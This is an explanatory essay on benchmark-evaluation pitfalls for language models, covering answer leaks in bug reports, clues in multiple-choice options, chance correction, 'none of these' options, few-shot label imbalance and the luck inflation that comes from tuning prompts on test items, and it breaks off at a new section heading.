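A wrong patch that passes weak tests is a real failure, so subtracting it makes sense. A correct patch for a report that contains the solution is harder to judge, because the system might have found the solution anyway. Counting all 82 of these patches as failures gives a score of 3.97%, and counting them all as successes gives 7.5%. The score without leaks should lie between the two.

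The same paper collected newer problems whose reports contain no solutions, and SWE-Agent with GPT-4 solved only 0.55% of them. This further drop is little evidence about the effect of leaks, because the new problems also date from after the models' training and may have been harder. The score of GPT-3.5 with a simple search tool actually rose, from 0.17% to 0.55%.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, still includes 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In October 2026, Yang, Qin and colleagues published *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, an audit that used those 50 tasks and 149 others from SWE-bench Verified. They matched each task to an ordinary problem report from the same project to see whether models do better on the famous problems than on similar ones. The models received the project's name and the report, and had to name up to three files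 that the fix would change.

Of the 199 benchmark bug reports, 63 (31.7%) gave the path or name of a correct file, as did 57 of the ordinary reports (28.6%). The similar rates suggest that such clues are a normal feature of bug reports, not a flaw peculiar to the benchmark. A test of the whole repair job could reasonably keep them, since a programmer would have them in real use, but in a test of finding the file, they are the answer.

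Yang and colleagues removed a pair if either report contained the answer, which eliminated 98 of the 199 pairs (49.2%). The loss was so large because both reports contained the answer in only 22 of those pairs. In the other 76, a report without the answer was removed along with one that had it.

The remaining reports were not representative of the original set. They averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed, probably because longer reports have more room to mention a file. The mix of projects also changed, because the rule removed 76.0% of the pairs from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but only 26.7% of those from Sphinx, a documentation tool. The search looked only for exact matches, so some less direct clues may remain.

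After one more pair was removed for another reason, GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark reports and 61% of the ordinary ones. The 95% interval for this 10-point difference runs from −3 to +23, so the difference could be due to chance. With all 199 pairs and the same amount of variation, the interval would have been about 9 points either way, just narrow enough to exclude zero, but the result would have included the leaks.

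### Masking, rebuilding, dropping or flagging

A tester can mask the answer, rebuild the case from earlier records, drop the item, or keep it and flag the leak. Each of these options has a different drawback.

| Remedy | What can remain | What the test can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the answer | Synonyms, telling symptoms and the effects of hindsight | Legitimate evidence that contains the same words |
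| Rebuild from earlier records | Hindsight in any section written later | Facts that people knew but did not write down at the time |
| Drop the item | Leaks that the search missed | Items, and with them the original mix of cases |
| Keep the item with a flag | The whole leak | Nothing, but the overall score stays inflated |

Masking takes little effort and is worth doing wherever the text states the answer, as the 30-point drop in *CLExEval* shows. It works poorly on text that someone wrote with the answer in mind, because masking enough words to undo the writer's choices would make the case unusable.

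Rebuilding addresses the cause of that problem, but it needs records with reliable dates. Zhu and colleagues found a triage record for only about 60% of admissions, so they had to drop some items. The rebuilt cases can also contain too little information. A model that scores 25% on the arrival accounts might do better with the questions a doctor would have asked, so that score probably understates what it could do at the bedside. If a benchmark can't be rebuilt, Zhu and colleagues suggest reporting a score from arrival information next to the usual one.

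Dropping items works best when leaks are few and unrelated to difficulty. Otherwise, it changes the test. Suppose a test has 100 long reports and 100 short ones, and a model that gets no help from leaks would solve 70% of the long ones and 50% of the short ones, or 60% overall. If 60 of the long reports contain leaks and the tester drops them, the score on the rest is (28 + 50) ÷ 140, or 55.7%, which is more than four points too low for the original set.

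In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues asked models to reproduce the code of a fix, and removed pairs in which the report contained a substantial line of that code. If the line appeared only in sample code showing how a function behaves, they kept the pair but recorded the match, so anyone who disagrees can still remove those pairs.

Flagging an item doesn't measure how much the leak helped, though. Flagged reports may be longer or clearer than the others, so a higher score on them could have another cause. Running each flagged item twice, with and without the leaking passage, is better because it keeps all the items and compares each case with itself. Removing a file name from a bug report is easy, but the whole text of a hospital summary may leak the answer, and the second run then needs an account from the time of the patient's arrival.

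## Does the list of allowed answers give too much away?

A tester can delete the answer from the case text, but it usually appears once more in the prompt, in the list of allowed answers. Whether it helps a model there depends on the kind of list. A label set never varies, so it can't point to the answer for any one item. A candidate list, as in a multiple-choice question, consists of options that someone wrote for a single item. Here is one for the greeting function:

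- A. `strcpy` can write past the end of `buf`.
- B. `printf` can write past the end of `buf`.
- C. `strcpy` can write past the end of `name`.
- D. `strcpy` can read past the end of `buf`.

A reader can work out that the correct answer is A without seeing the code, because B, C and D each differ from A by one word but from one another by two. This happens whenever a test writer creates the wrong options by changing one part of the right one. The list also reveals that the function has a flaw, because it has no option for sound code.

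### How much of a score is luck?

Both kinds of list determine how often a model would be right by guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the items and picks evenly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

a = s + (1 − s)/k

Solving for s gives the chance correction:

s = (a − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

The result is 0 for random guessing, 1 for a perfect score and below 0 for worse than guessing. An accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.40 with two labels, but (0.70 − 0.02) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.69 with fifty. The correction can reverse which of two tests has the higher score. Llama 4 Maverick's 50.2% on classifying code as safe or vulnerable becomes 0.004, while the 25.4% that models scored on the emergency patients, with 50 diagnosis groups, becomes 0.24.

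The formula assumes that the labels are equally common. If 90% of the programs in a test are safe, a model that always answers "safe" scores 90%, which the formula turns into an undeserved 0.80. Replacing 1/k with the share of the most common label lowers the adjusted score to 0.

The correction for guessing also assumes that a model either identifies the right answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can always rule out two of four options, and guesses between the other two, scores 50% on average. Its corrected score is 0.33, the same as if it had identified a third of the answers and guessed the rest, although it can't identify any with certainty.

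### Points for ruling out wrong options

Eliminating options is a skill, but it is often easier than recognising the right answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much elimination contributes to scores by merging the options of several related questions. For QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, it puts all twenty options from five questions about the same passage into one list, and the model has to assign a different option to each question. A model that recognises the right answers should do as well as before, but one that was choosing the least implausible of four options now also has to reject the answers to the other questions.

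All eleven models did worse with the merged list. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. Part of the drop comes from guessing, because a random guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 5% with twenty. After the chance correction, Gemini goes from 0.94 to 0.92 and Qwen from 0.61 to 0.44, so most of Qwen's loss remains. The merged list can also change how models rank. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b led Google's Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points with separate lists and trailed it by 2.1 with the merged one.

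A longer prompt with more to keep track of could also lower scores. Eltahir and colleagues checked this by filling the list with correct answers from other passages instead of the original wrong options. The list was just as long, but every model scored at least as well as on the ordinary test, so length was not the problem. A smaller worry is that an option from one question may also answer another. Three screening models flagged this possibility in 7.5% of the questions, so models may have lost some points unfairly.

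### Choosing an answer without the question

If the options alone give away the answer, a model should be able to pick it with the question deleted. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Does Question Really Matter?* with 17 open models on six multiple-choice tests. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% without the question and 89.2% with it. Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% without the question on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Models stayed close to chance in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options look alike.

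The researchers then looked for the cause and ruled out a preference for certain positions, since shuffling the options barely changed the results. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the average went from 38.4% to 38.2%.

Next, they kept each correct option but replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. A model that chooses the correct answer only because it is more familiar should still choose it. Qwen2-72B's MMLU score fell to 35.3%, which is still above chance, so familiarity explains some of the success but not most of it.

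That left contamination. Cao and colleagues trained models on test questions and found that accuracy without the question rose with the number of questions in the training data, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. They also trained models on 15 subjects from a test and compared those with 15 subjects they had left out:

| Model and test | Subjects in the training data | Subjects left out |
|---|---|---|
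| LLaMA-3-8B on CMMLU, a Chinese test | 33.3% → 62.9% | 32.0% → 34.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU | 30.8% → 63.1% | 27.7% → 36.5% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause. Their experiments show that it can produce the effect and that it matters more than the position of the options. They can't show how much of the original 17 models' success it explains, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what those models were trained on. The drop after replacing the wrong options could also have another cause. New wrong options break up patterns like the one in the greeting function's list, so a model that relied on such patterns would do worse even if it had never seen the test.

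LLaMA-2-7B gained almost 9 points on the subjects left out of training. It can't have done this by memorising their answers, so it had probably also learned something about what correct options tend to look like.

Models that reason before answering may be able to guess the question from the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that the strategies these models use without the question often also appear in their reasoning when they have it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, reports that ordinary accuracy is much higher on items a model can answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on items the toolkit flags as containing shortcuts. A correct answer without the question is therefore a reason to inspect an item, but it doesn't prove that the item is bad or that the model has seen it before.

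This matters for Cao and colleagues' cleaning method. They shuffle each item's options four times and discard the item if any model in the pool picks the correct one at least twice without seeing the question. A model guessing at random would meet that condition 26% of the time. In their trial with 5,000 contaminated and 5,000 clean items, the reported recall of 84.7% and precision of 76.4% imply that the method wrongly flagged about 1,300 clean items, which is also 26%. With 17 models in the pool, the method is likely to discard many sound questions. Scores on the remaining HellaSwag questions were 22.8 points lower on average, but the method tends to discard items that models get right, so contamination may not account for the whole drop.

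### Dashes instead of letters

A list can help a model through its layout as well as its content. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) demonstrated this with NonsenseQA, a test of 1,000 meaningless questions. Each question is a string of 5 to 20 random words, followed by four options also made of random words. A program arbitrarily marks one option as correct, so knowledge cannot raise a model's score above 25%.

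The prompts also contained five solved questions, and the researchers moved the correct option to the same position in all five and in the test question. With the usual letters A to D, 13 models averaged between 40% and 95%. Some, such as gpt-oss-20b, referred to the earlier answers in their reasoning.

Their remedy keeps the options but changes how the prompt presents them and how the tester reads the reply:

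1. Put a dash in front of every option instead of a letter.
2. Ask the model to think step by step and end with "the answer is", followed by the exact wording of its chosen option.
3. Extract that wording with a program. If the phrase is missing, the program looks for "Answer:", then for the text of any option, and finally takes the last sentence.
4. Use a small language model to turn the extracted answer and each option into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The option whose vector points in the most similar direction counts as the model's choice.

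On NonsenseQA, this brought the averages down to between 27% and 54%. The next table shows accuracy on real tests, averaged over the 13 models. The last column gives the variance of a model's accuracy across positions of the correct option, divided by the same variance with letters, so a value below 1 means steadier scores than with letters.

| Test | Letters | Dashes and full answers | Variance ratio |
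|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.3% | 74.7% | 0.11 |
| ARC | 90.9% | 88.7% | 0.33 |
| GPQA | 37.3% | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| INCLUDE, in four European languages | 67.6% | 64.3% | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro, with ten options | 49.7% | 46.0% | 0.99 |

Overall, the variance fell to a third, so the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation) shrank by about 43%. On MMLU-Pro, the variance hardly changed. In a timing trial with one model, the method added about 3% to the running time.

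Nowak and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which fits the average for GPQA but not every model, since gpt-oss-20b lost 12 points on MMLU-Pro. Models had earned some of the lost points only because the solved questions revealed the position of the answer. GPQA gives a better estimate of the loss caused by the new format itself, because its solved questions stayed the same while the correct option moved. The average loss there was only one point, although gpt-oss-20b lost nine.

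With this method, models can still prefer options in certain positions, and the wrong options can still give away the right one. The method also introduces a new source of error, because a reply that paraphrases an option may be matched to the wrong one when the options differ by a single word, as they do for the greeting function. The researchers compared different matching models only on CommonsenseQA, where the options are mostly short and easy to tell apart.

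### Taking the correct answer off the list

A model that chooses from a list can usually count on one option being right. The Know-No benchmark, from *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024), tests models with and without that guarantee. It has three tasks:

- sorting 1,000 bank customers' messages into 77 types of request, the same for every message
- answering 1,000 questions about children's stories, with four options each
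- choosing the missing equation in 1,049 passages from research papers, again with four options each

Every model first answered with the correct label in the list. The researchers then removed it and tried three prompts. One added "none-of-them" as an option, another allowed that reply in the instruction, and the last gave no hint that the correct label might be missing. For this last prompt, people read the replies and accepted either a statement that no option was right or a correct answer of the model's own. The combined score, called OmniAccuracy, is

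½ × (accuracy with the correct label + average accuracy without it)

| Task and participant | Label present | "None" as option | "None" in instruction | No hint | OmniAccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, people | 100% | 96% | 97% | 93% | 97.7% |
| Stories, GPT-4o | 98.7% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 41.3% | 83.0% |
| Stories, Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 49.8% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 77.9% |
| Bank messages, GPT-4o | 69.4% | 1.8% | 6.2% | 1.6% | 36.3% |
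| Equations, GPT-4o | 44.7% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 23.2% |

Four volunteers each answered 25 questions per condition. The comparison is small, but the gap on the stories is too wide to be due to chance.

The other results are harder to interpret. The prompt without a hint includes the instruction to "return the correct option(s)", which implies that there is one, so a model that picks the nearest option may just be following instructions. There are 77 types of bank request, so some of the remaining labels may also be close enough to be defensible. A model could also get a high OmniAccuracy by choosing "none" whenever a prompt allows it. This would not lower its score on items with the correct label, because the standard prompt for those does not offer "none".

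Later models do better but still make this mistake. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. The models could reply "ABSTAIN" and were warned of a penalty for wrong answers. To separate this mistake from ignorance, Kim and Jung looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the ordinary test. With the correct option removed, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano on 45.5%.

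Telling the model to abstain if no choice was correct made far more difference than the size of the penalty. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of such questions when the prompt only explained the scoring, and on 9.1% when it also included this instruction. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed the model's error rate by at most about one percentage point.

Kim and Jung removed the correct option from every question in this part of the test, so a model that always abstained would have scored perfectly. Eltahir and colleagues avoided that problem by removing the correct option from only two of every five questions and counting both failures to abstain on those questions and abstentions on the rest. When "none of these" was printed among the options, Qwen3-32B answered 52% of the questions that had no correct option and declined 11% of those that did. When only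 the instruction mentioned "none", it answered 78% of the questions without a correct option. Gemini 3.8 Flash was less sensitive to the format, answering 10% of those questions when "none of these" was a printed option and 12% when only the instruction mentioned it. These models answered without first reasoning at length, so their results may understate what they can do.

### What each choice costs in scoring

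Keeping the list makes scoring easiest, since a program can compare the reply with the target label. There is rarely a reason to remove a label set, because the prompt would then be underspecified. Candidate lists are just as easy to score, but a model can earn points by eliminating options or using clues in their wording. A tester who keeps a candidate list can at least report a chance-corrected score and the model's accuracy when it sees only the options. Simple classifiers trained on features of the options can also reveal clues.

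Adding "none of these" keeps the scoring automatic but makes the result depend on how a model treats that option. In Know-No, replacing one wrong equation with "none-of-them" while leaving the correct one in the list barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy, but Llama 3's fell from 30.3% to 15.3%. The exact wording can also matter. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), the older model GPT-3.5 was given five options and was right 16.7% of the time when the correct choice was always "Something else", compared with 32.3% when that choice read "None of the above". The difference almost disappeared with eleven options.

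Removing the correct option from some items requires checking that no other option is also correct. Kim and Jung excluded 119 of 1,237 mathematics questions, 47 because of errors in the answer key and 72 because another option could be correct. In one excluded question, the key gave the ratio of toucans to parrots as 1:04, but the list also contained 15:60, which is the same ratio. Without these exclusions, GPT-5's rate of wrong choices over all the questions would have been 17.5% instead of 11.6%. They also excluded 60 of a set of 400 MMLU questions from many subjects.

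*Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports far less trouble with altered questions. The researchers replaced removed answers with options from unrelated questions and told the model what to reply if no option was right. Human reviewers judged 99.9% of the answers to a sample of altered MMLU questions correct. But that sample also included other changes, such as new labels and shuffled options, which can't create a second correct answer. Because the changes were mixed, we also can't tell how much the removals contributed to GPT-4o's drop on MMLU from 83.5% to 68.8%.

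A list of options can help a model even when the correct one is missing. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that larger models are better at exploiting the options even then. The wrong options may show what form the answer should take or roughly how large a number should be.

Asking for a free answer removes all of these clues. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 2,576 medical questions with and without the options, and accuracy was 31.3 points lower without them. Guessing can't explain the whole drop, because with four or more options it adds at most 25 points, and that much only for a model that knows nothing. The accuracy gap between small and large models was also smaller with the options than without them.

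Free answers make the score less certain, because someone has to decide whether each one matches the key. If the key names a particular type of heart attack, a strict grader would reject "heart attack" and make the drop in score from removing the options look larger than it is. Language models can do this grading, but they make mistakes, as GPT-4o did when it judged explanations of vulnerabilities. Some questions, such as "Which of the following is the smallest?", also make no sense without their options. A tester who switches to free answers has to rewrite or drop those questions, and should have people grade a sample of the replies to estimate the grader's error rate.

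## Can answers enter through worked examples or prompt tuning?

Test answers can still influence a prompt that has a neutral instruction, clean case text and a fair list of options. Worked examples can introduce them, because every example is a solved item. Trying many prompts on the test and keeping the one with the highest score can also let the answers influence the prompt, although none appear in it.

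### Examples too close to the test

Testers often add worked examples to make a vague task clear. The simplest leak is an example that is also a test item, so the model only has to copy the answer. This can happen by accident if the tester draws the examples from the same dataset as the test items.

A worked example can also help a model guess the answer if it is a different question with the same answer. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of how well language models analyse spectra from condensed matter physics, reports that models sometimes repeated an example's answer instead of working out the answer to the test question. The benchmark therefore uses only examples whose answers differ from the test question's. This only works if a task has many possible answers. If the only labels are SAFE and VULNERABLE, one example of each covers every answer in the test.

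Worked examples can also come from the same person as the test item. In *Prompting is not enough*, Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in their own study of conversations between surgeons and the families of children with scoliosis. They had 21 recordings of 19 patients, two of whom appeared twice. The task was to label 7,566 short segments of speech for 12 behaviours, such as explaining a risk. One method they tried was a prompt with four worked examples from the same collection.

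Splitting the data by recording could put one recording of a child in the training data and the other in the test data. The worked examples had the same problem, because excluding the recording under test still let in examples from the same child's other recording. This affected 3 of the 21 recordings, out of only four that had another recording of the same child.

Another leak came from storing the model's predictions for reuse:

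1. The researchers ran the prompts once for every patient, using examples only from other patients, and saved the predictions.
2. They held out one patient, A, and used the saved predictions for the other 18 to fit a second model, which combined them with the output of a trained classifier.
3. Some of those saved predictions came from prompts that contained labelled segments from A.
4. They tested the second model on A.

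The prompts for A never contained A's labels, but those labels had helped shape the model that made the final decision. This affected 3 of the 19 rounds. Modenesi and colleagues did not estimate how much any of the leaks changed the scores and left the affected results out of their main comparison. The effect of the saved predictions was probably small, because A's labels could reach the final decision only through the second model's few weights. An example from the same child's other recording is a more direct leak.

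Their remedy is to choose the examples again in each round, after setting the test patient aside. This can require up to 19 times as many runs of the language model, which is why researchers are tempted to save the predictions.

### Eight examples with the same label

Examples from unrelated sources can still distort a score if their labels are unbalanced. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight examples were labelled "cat" and the right answer was "dog", accuracy was 0% to 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Three of the models also judged sentiment, temperature and size. When every example had the label that was wrong for the test question, these models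 scored below 15% on every task, 64 to 100 percentage points lower than with balanced examples.

These figures cover only items whose correct label was missing from the examples. Examples that favor one label push a model towards it, as does an instruction that presupposes the answer, so their effect on the overall score depends on the mix of items. If a security test and its examples contain only flawed code, the examples will raise the score.

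With seven "cat" examples and one "dog", Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dogs right, compared with 0% when all eight were cats. A single "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first. Liu suggests ending the prompt with a correct example that has a different label. However, a model that copies the last label would also get every dog right, so the result doesn't show that the model had gone back to judging the descriptions. Balancing the labels and shuffling the examples for each item is safer.

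The examples should also include every label. In a version with four animals, leaving "dog" out of the examples lowered the models' probability for "dog" by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4 compared with a balanced set. Wrong labels did less harm than unbalanced ones. Accuracy on this version was 45% to 73% when Liu assigned the labels at random, but fell to 0% when all the examples shared one wrong label.

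The six models were base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants. Two assistant models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when given the prompt as plain text. In the usual chat format, the gap shrank to 18 points for one and reversed for the other. Liu tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be much weaker in today's leading models.

### The best of several equally good prompts

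A tester who tries sixteen prompt wordings on a test and reports the best one has used the test's answers to choose the prompt. The chosen wording contains no answers and passes a check that the prompt is the same for every item, but it scored best partly because it happened to suit these items.

Suppose all the wordings are equally good. Let n be the number of test items and d the share of items on which one wording gives a right answer and another a wrong one. The best of N wordings will then score above its true accuracy by roughly

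expected gain ≈ κ · √(d ÷ 2n)

Here κ is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives it as 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. The formula depends on d because items answered correctly under every wording, or under none, can't distinguish the wordings.

With sixteen wordings, 200 items and d = 10%, the gain is 1.77 × √(0.10 ÷ 400), or 2.8 points. If every wording has a true accuracy of 70%, the tester can expect to report 72.8%, but the same prompt will average 70% on new items. The table gives the gain in points for other cases with d = 10%.

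| Test items | Best of 4 wordings | Best of 16 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 800 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Prompt wordings differ in quality, so part of a gain from tuning may be genuine. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, show how to estimate the part due to luck. They compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt on CivilComments, a test of detecting toxic comments, and scored each prompt on the group of comments where it did worst. They then resampled the test items 4,000 times, each time recalculating every prompt's gain and subtracting the gain first observed for that prompt. The remaining differences are noise, and the largest one in each resample, averaged over all the resamples, estimates how much the best prompt would gain by chance.

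The best prompt on CivilComments gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected from luck. On MultiNLI, a test of spotting contradictions between sentences, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, more than the 1.4 expected from luck. Two MultiNLI prompts had statistically significant gains, but neither gain held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, so a prompt that really improves one model's score may be useless for comparing several models.

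### Repeated searches and optimisers that see the answers

Luck inflates a prompt's score more when a search reuses the same few items many times. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions in rounds, keeping the best of four rewrites whenever it beat the current instruction. When they used 16 items to choose between instructions, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. They also ran GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, with 16 items on a question-sorting task. The score on those items rose by 38.8 points, while accuracy on unseen items rose by 19.2.

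Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found a smaller effect in a less extreme setting. They tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. When they chose and scored the winning prompt on the same items, it scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method. But that reference gives all the shortlisted prompts nearly equal weight, so a better prompt should beat it even without luck. When they chose the winner on one half of the items and scored it on the other, the averages fell by only 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is a better estimate of the part due to luck.

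The inflation can be much larger if the optimiser sees the test items and their answers, not just a score. In a diagnostic experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser received test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't. An optimiser with this access can copy the items into the prompt or write rules that fit only those items. In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud withheld the test items and told the optimiser not to reuse any scenario it had seen, even with the names changed. They also searched the finished prompts for runs of eight words copied from the benchmarks, a check that can't find paraphrases. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had none, and the other three contained only stock phrases.

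*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a program that improves guidelines for writing prompts. Without restrictions, the program drifted towards guidelines that put the reference answer into the prompts. A filter that rejects such prompts reduced the problem, but it catches only surface-level leaks.

### True few-shot learning

For language models, this criticism goes back to *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021). Researchers were reporting that models could learn a task from a few examples, but many had used large labelled sets to choose the prompt. Perez and colleagues reserved the term "true few-shot learning" for cases where the few examples are also the only data used to choose the prompt.

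They tested two ways of choosing a prompt with just five examples. Cross-validation puts four examples in the prompt, records how much probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this with each example held out in turn. The other method, based on minimum description length, has the model predict each example from only the ones before it. Both methods choose the prompt that leads the model to give the correct answers the highest probability.

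On a test of factual knowledge with about twelve prompts per type of fact, the chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, closing only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For GPT-3, the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Using up to 40 examples brought no consistent improvement, though Perez and colleagues tried this only with smaller models.

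The gap of 5 to 7 points probably includes some luck, because the researchers seem to have picked and scored the best prompt on the same items. With twelve prompts, about 120 items and d = 10%, the formula above gives a chance gain of about 3 points. That doesn't weaken their criticism, since someone with only five labelled examples couldn't have obtained the higher score.

The same problem affected ADAPET, then a leading method for learning from few examples. It averaged 77.2 on a set of language tasks with the best settings, but only about 73 when Perez and colleagues chose the settings using 32 examples, which put it behind two older methods.

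Tom Silver makes the argument for current models in the essay *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026). Researchers used to adjust a few numerical settings, but now they can also reword a prompt in endless ways. Silver reworded a prompt for planning problems until GPT-4.1 solved 80% of ten tasks, then reworded it until the model solved 30%. Neither prompt looks suspicious. The better one asks the model to imagine it is telling a story, and the worse one is a conventional request to think step by step. Readers therefore can't tell from the final prompt how much tuning went into it. With only ten tasks and no new ones to test the prompts on, much of the 50-point difference may be luck, which is the danger Silver warns about.

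Prompt tuning can inflate published scores without any intention to cheat. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) looked at embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. For most of the models, the published score was above the median score across a range of plausible prompts. Developers may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

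### Separate data for tuning and testing

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) divides the labelled data into three parts. The tester uses 10 to 20% to write and revise prompts freely, 40 to 60% to compare a fixed list of candidate prompts, and 20 to 30% to score the best one. The tester may not change the prompts after seeing the comparison results. The guide also keeps evaluation items out of the worked examples.

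Dividing the items makes the final score less precise. Suppose a tester has 500 labelled items and a model with a true accuracy of 70%. A score from all 500 has a standard error of about 2 points, while a score from a final part of 125 has one of about 4. Choosing the best of sixteen equal wordings on all 500 items would add a bias of 1.8 points when d is 10%. For a single score, the division can therefore do more harm than the bias it removes. But the tester can report the random error as an interval, whereas readers can't see the bias, which also favours whoever tried the most wordings.

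Choosing instructions on too few items can also reduce performance. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a small Qwen model gained 13.7 points on unseen questions when it chose its instructions using 16 items, and 24.2 points when it used 256. On school mathematics problems, the larger set made no clear difference. Hu and Tang also propose scoring the first and last prompts on 64 items not used in the search. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

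When items share a source, the tester should keep everything from one person, document or software project in the same part of the data, and take worked examples only from the development part. This leaves few sources to work with when a label is rare. In the study of surgical consultations, one behaviour appeared in only ten passages from six patients, so using one of those patients for examples would leave five for everything else. Balancing the example labels may also lead a model to treat flawed and sound code as equally common in real use.

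If the prompt is frozen, a tester who notices a badly worded definition during the final test can't correct it and reuse the same items. Perez and colleagues recommend running the final test once if possible, and reporting every prompt considered and the number of test runs. If labelled items are scarce, the tester can instead write one prompt in advance and not tune it. The model may do worse than with a better wording, but every labelled item not used as a worked example can then go into the test.

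## What is lost when the prompt says too little?

A prompt with only the case text has no instruction that could give away the answer. But it also doesn't tell the model what to decide, so the reply may contain no verdict to score.

Prompts almost this bare are common in research. Pecher and colleagues trace many of them to the 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text. Later studies reused these prompts to measure how much small changes in wording affect language models. Pecher's team suspected that the missing instructions caused much of the effect.

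### Ten minimal prompts and ten full ones

They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned versions are the kind used as assistants. Three of the seven datasets involve classifying text: film reviews (two labels), news articles (four labels) and texts that express an emotion (seven labels). The other four consist of multiple-choice questions. Each dataset had ten minimal prompts and ten full ones.

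| Task | A minimal prompt | A full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | The review, then "All in all, the film was" | "Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive", then the review and "Sentiment:" |
| Multiple choice | The question and its options, then "Everything points to" | "Respond only with the letter corresponding to the correct choice", then the question, its options and "Answer:" |

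The minimal multiple-choice prompts still contain the options, so they mainly lack a clear instruction. When the tester took the most probable letter as the answer, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts and by 2 to 3 points across the full ones. The average was only about 3 points higher with the full prompts. Averaging over many minimal prompts would therefore give nearly the same score as using full ones, but the score from a single minimal prompt could be far off.

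The instruction may not fully explain this. The ten full multiple-choice prompts all end with "Answer:", after which a letter is a natural next token. Only two of the ten minimal prompts do. The rest end with phrases such as "I think it is", or with the last option, where a letter is less natural. Adding "Answer:" to every minimal prompt would show how much of the spread comes from the endings.

Full instructions sometimes did worse than minimal prompts. On AG News, a set of news articles, the minimal prompts did better for every model. The base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B also sometimes did worse with full instructions on the film reviews and emotions. Pecher and colleagues suggest that small or old base models handle longer instructions poorly, or that something in the dataset reveals the answers. The minimal prompts for AG News are also more detailed than those for the other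 datasets. One ends with "I think the news can be classified as", which nearly states the task and makes a topic the obvious next word. This could explain why the minimal prompts did well, but not why the full ones did worse.

Two worked examples per label improved accuracy more consistently than any other remedy, even without an instruction, because they show both the task and the allowed answers. Instruction-tuned models also scored higher than base models, by 1 to 15 points with minimal prompts and 6 to 21 with full ones. When instruction-tuned models were given worked examples, full prompts almost always scored higher than minimal ones.

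A bare prompt might only prevent a model from expressing an answer that it has already computed. To test this, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the output of each model layer. For film reviews and news, the classifiers found the right label about equally well with either kind of prompt, so the missing instruction mostly affected the models' final output. For multiple-choice questions, the classifiers were about 10 points less accurate with minimal prompts, which suggests that the models had also processed the questions less well. But the classifiers learned from labelled items, so they could pick up the task that the prompt had left out. Their success shows that the information was in the models, but the models might not have used it.

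### Probabilities and written replies can disagree

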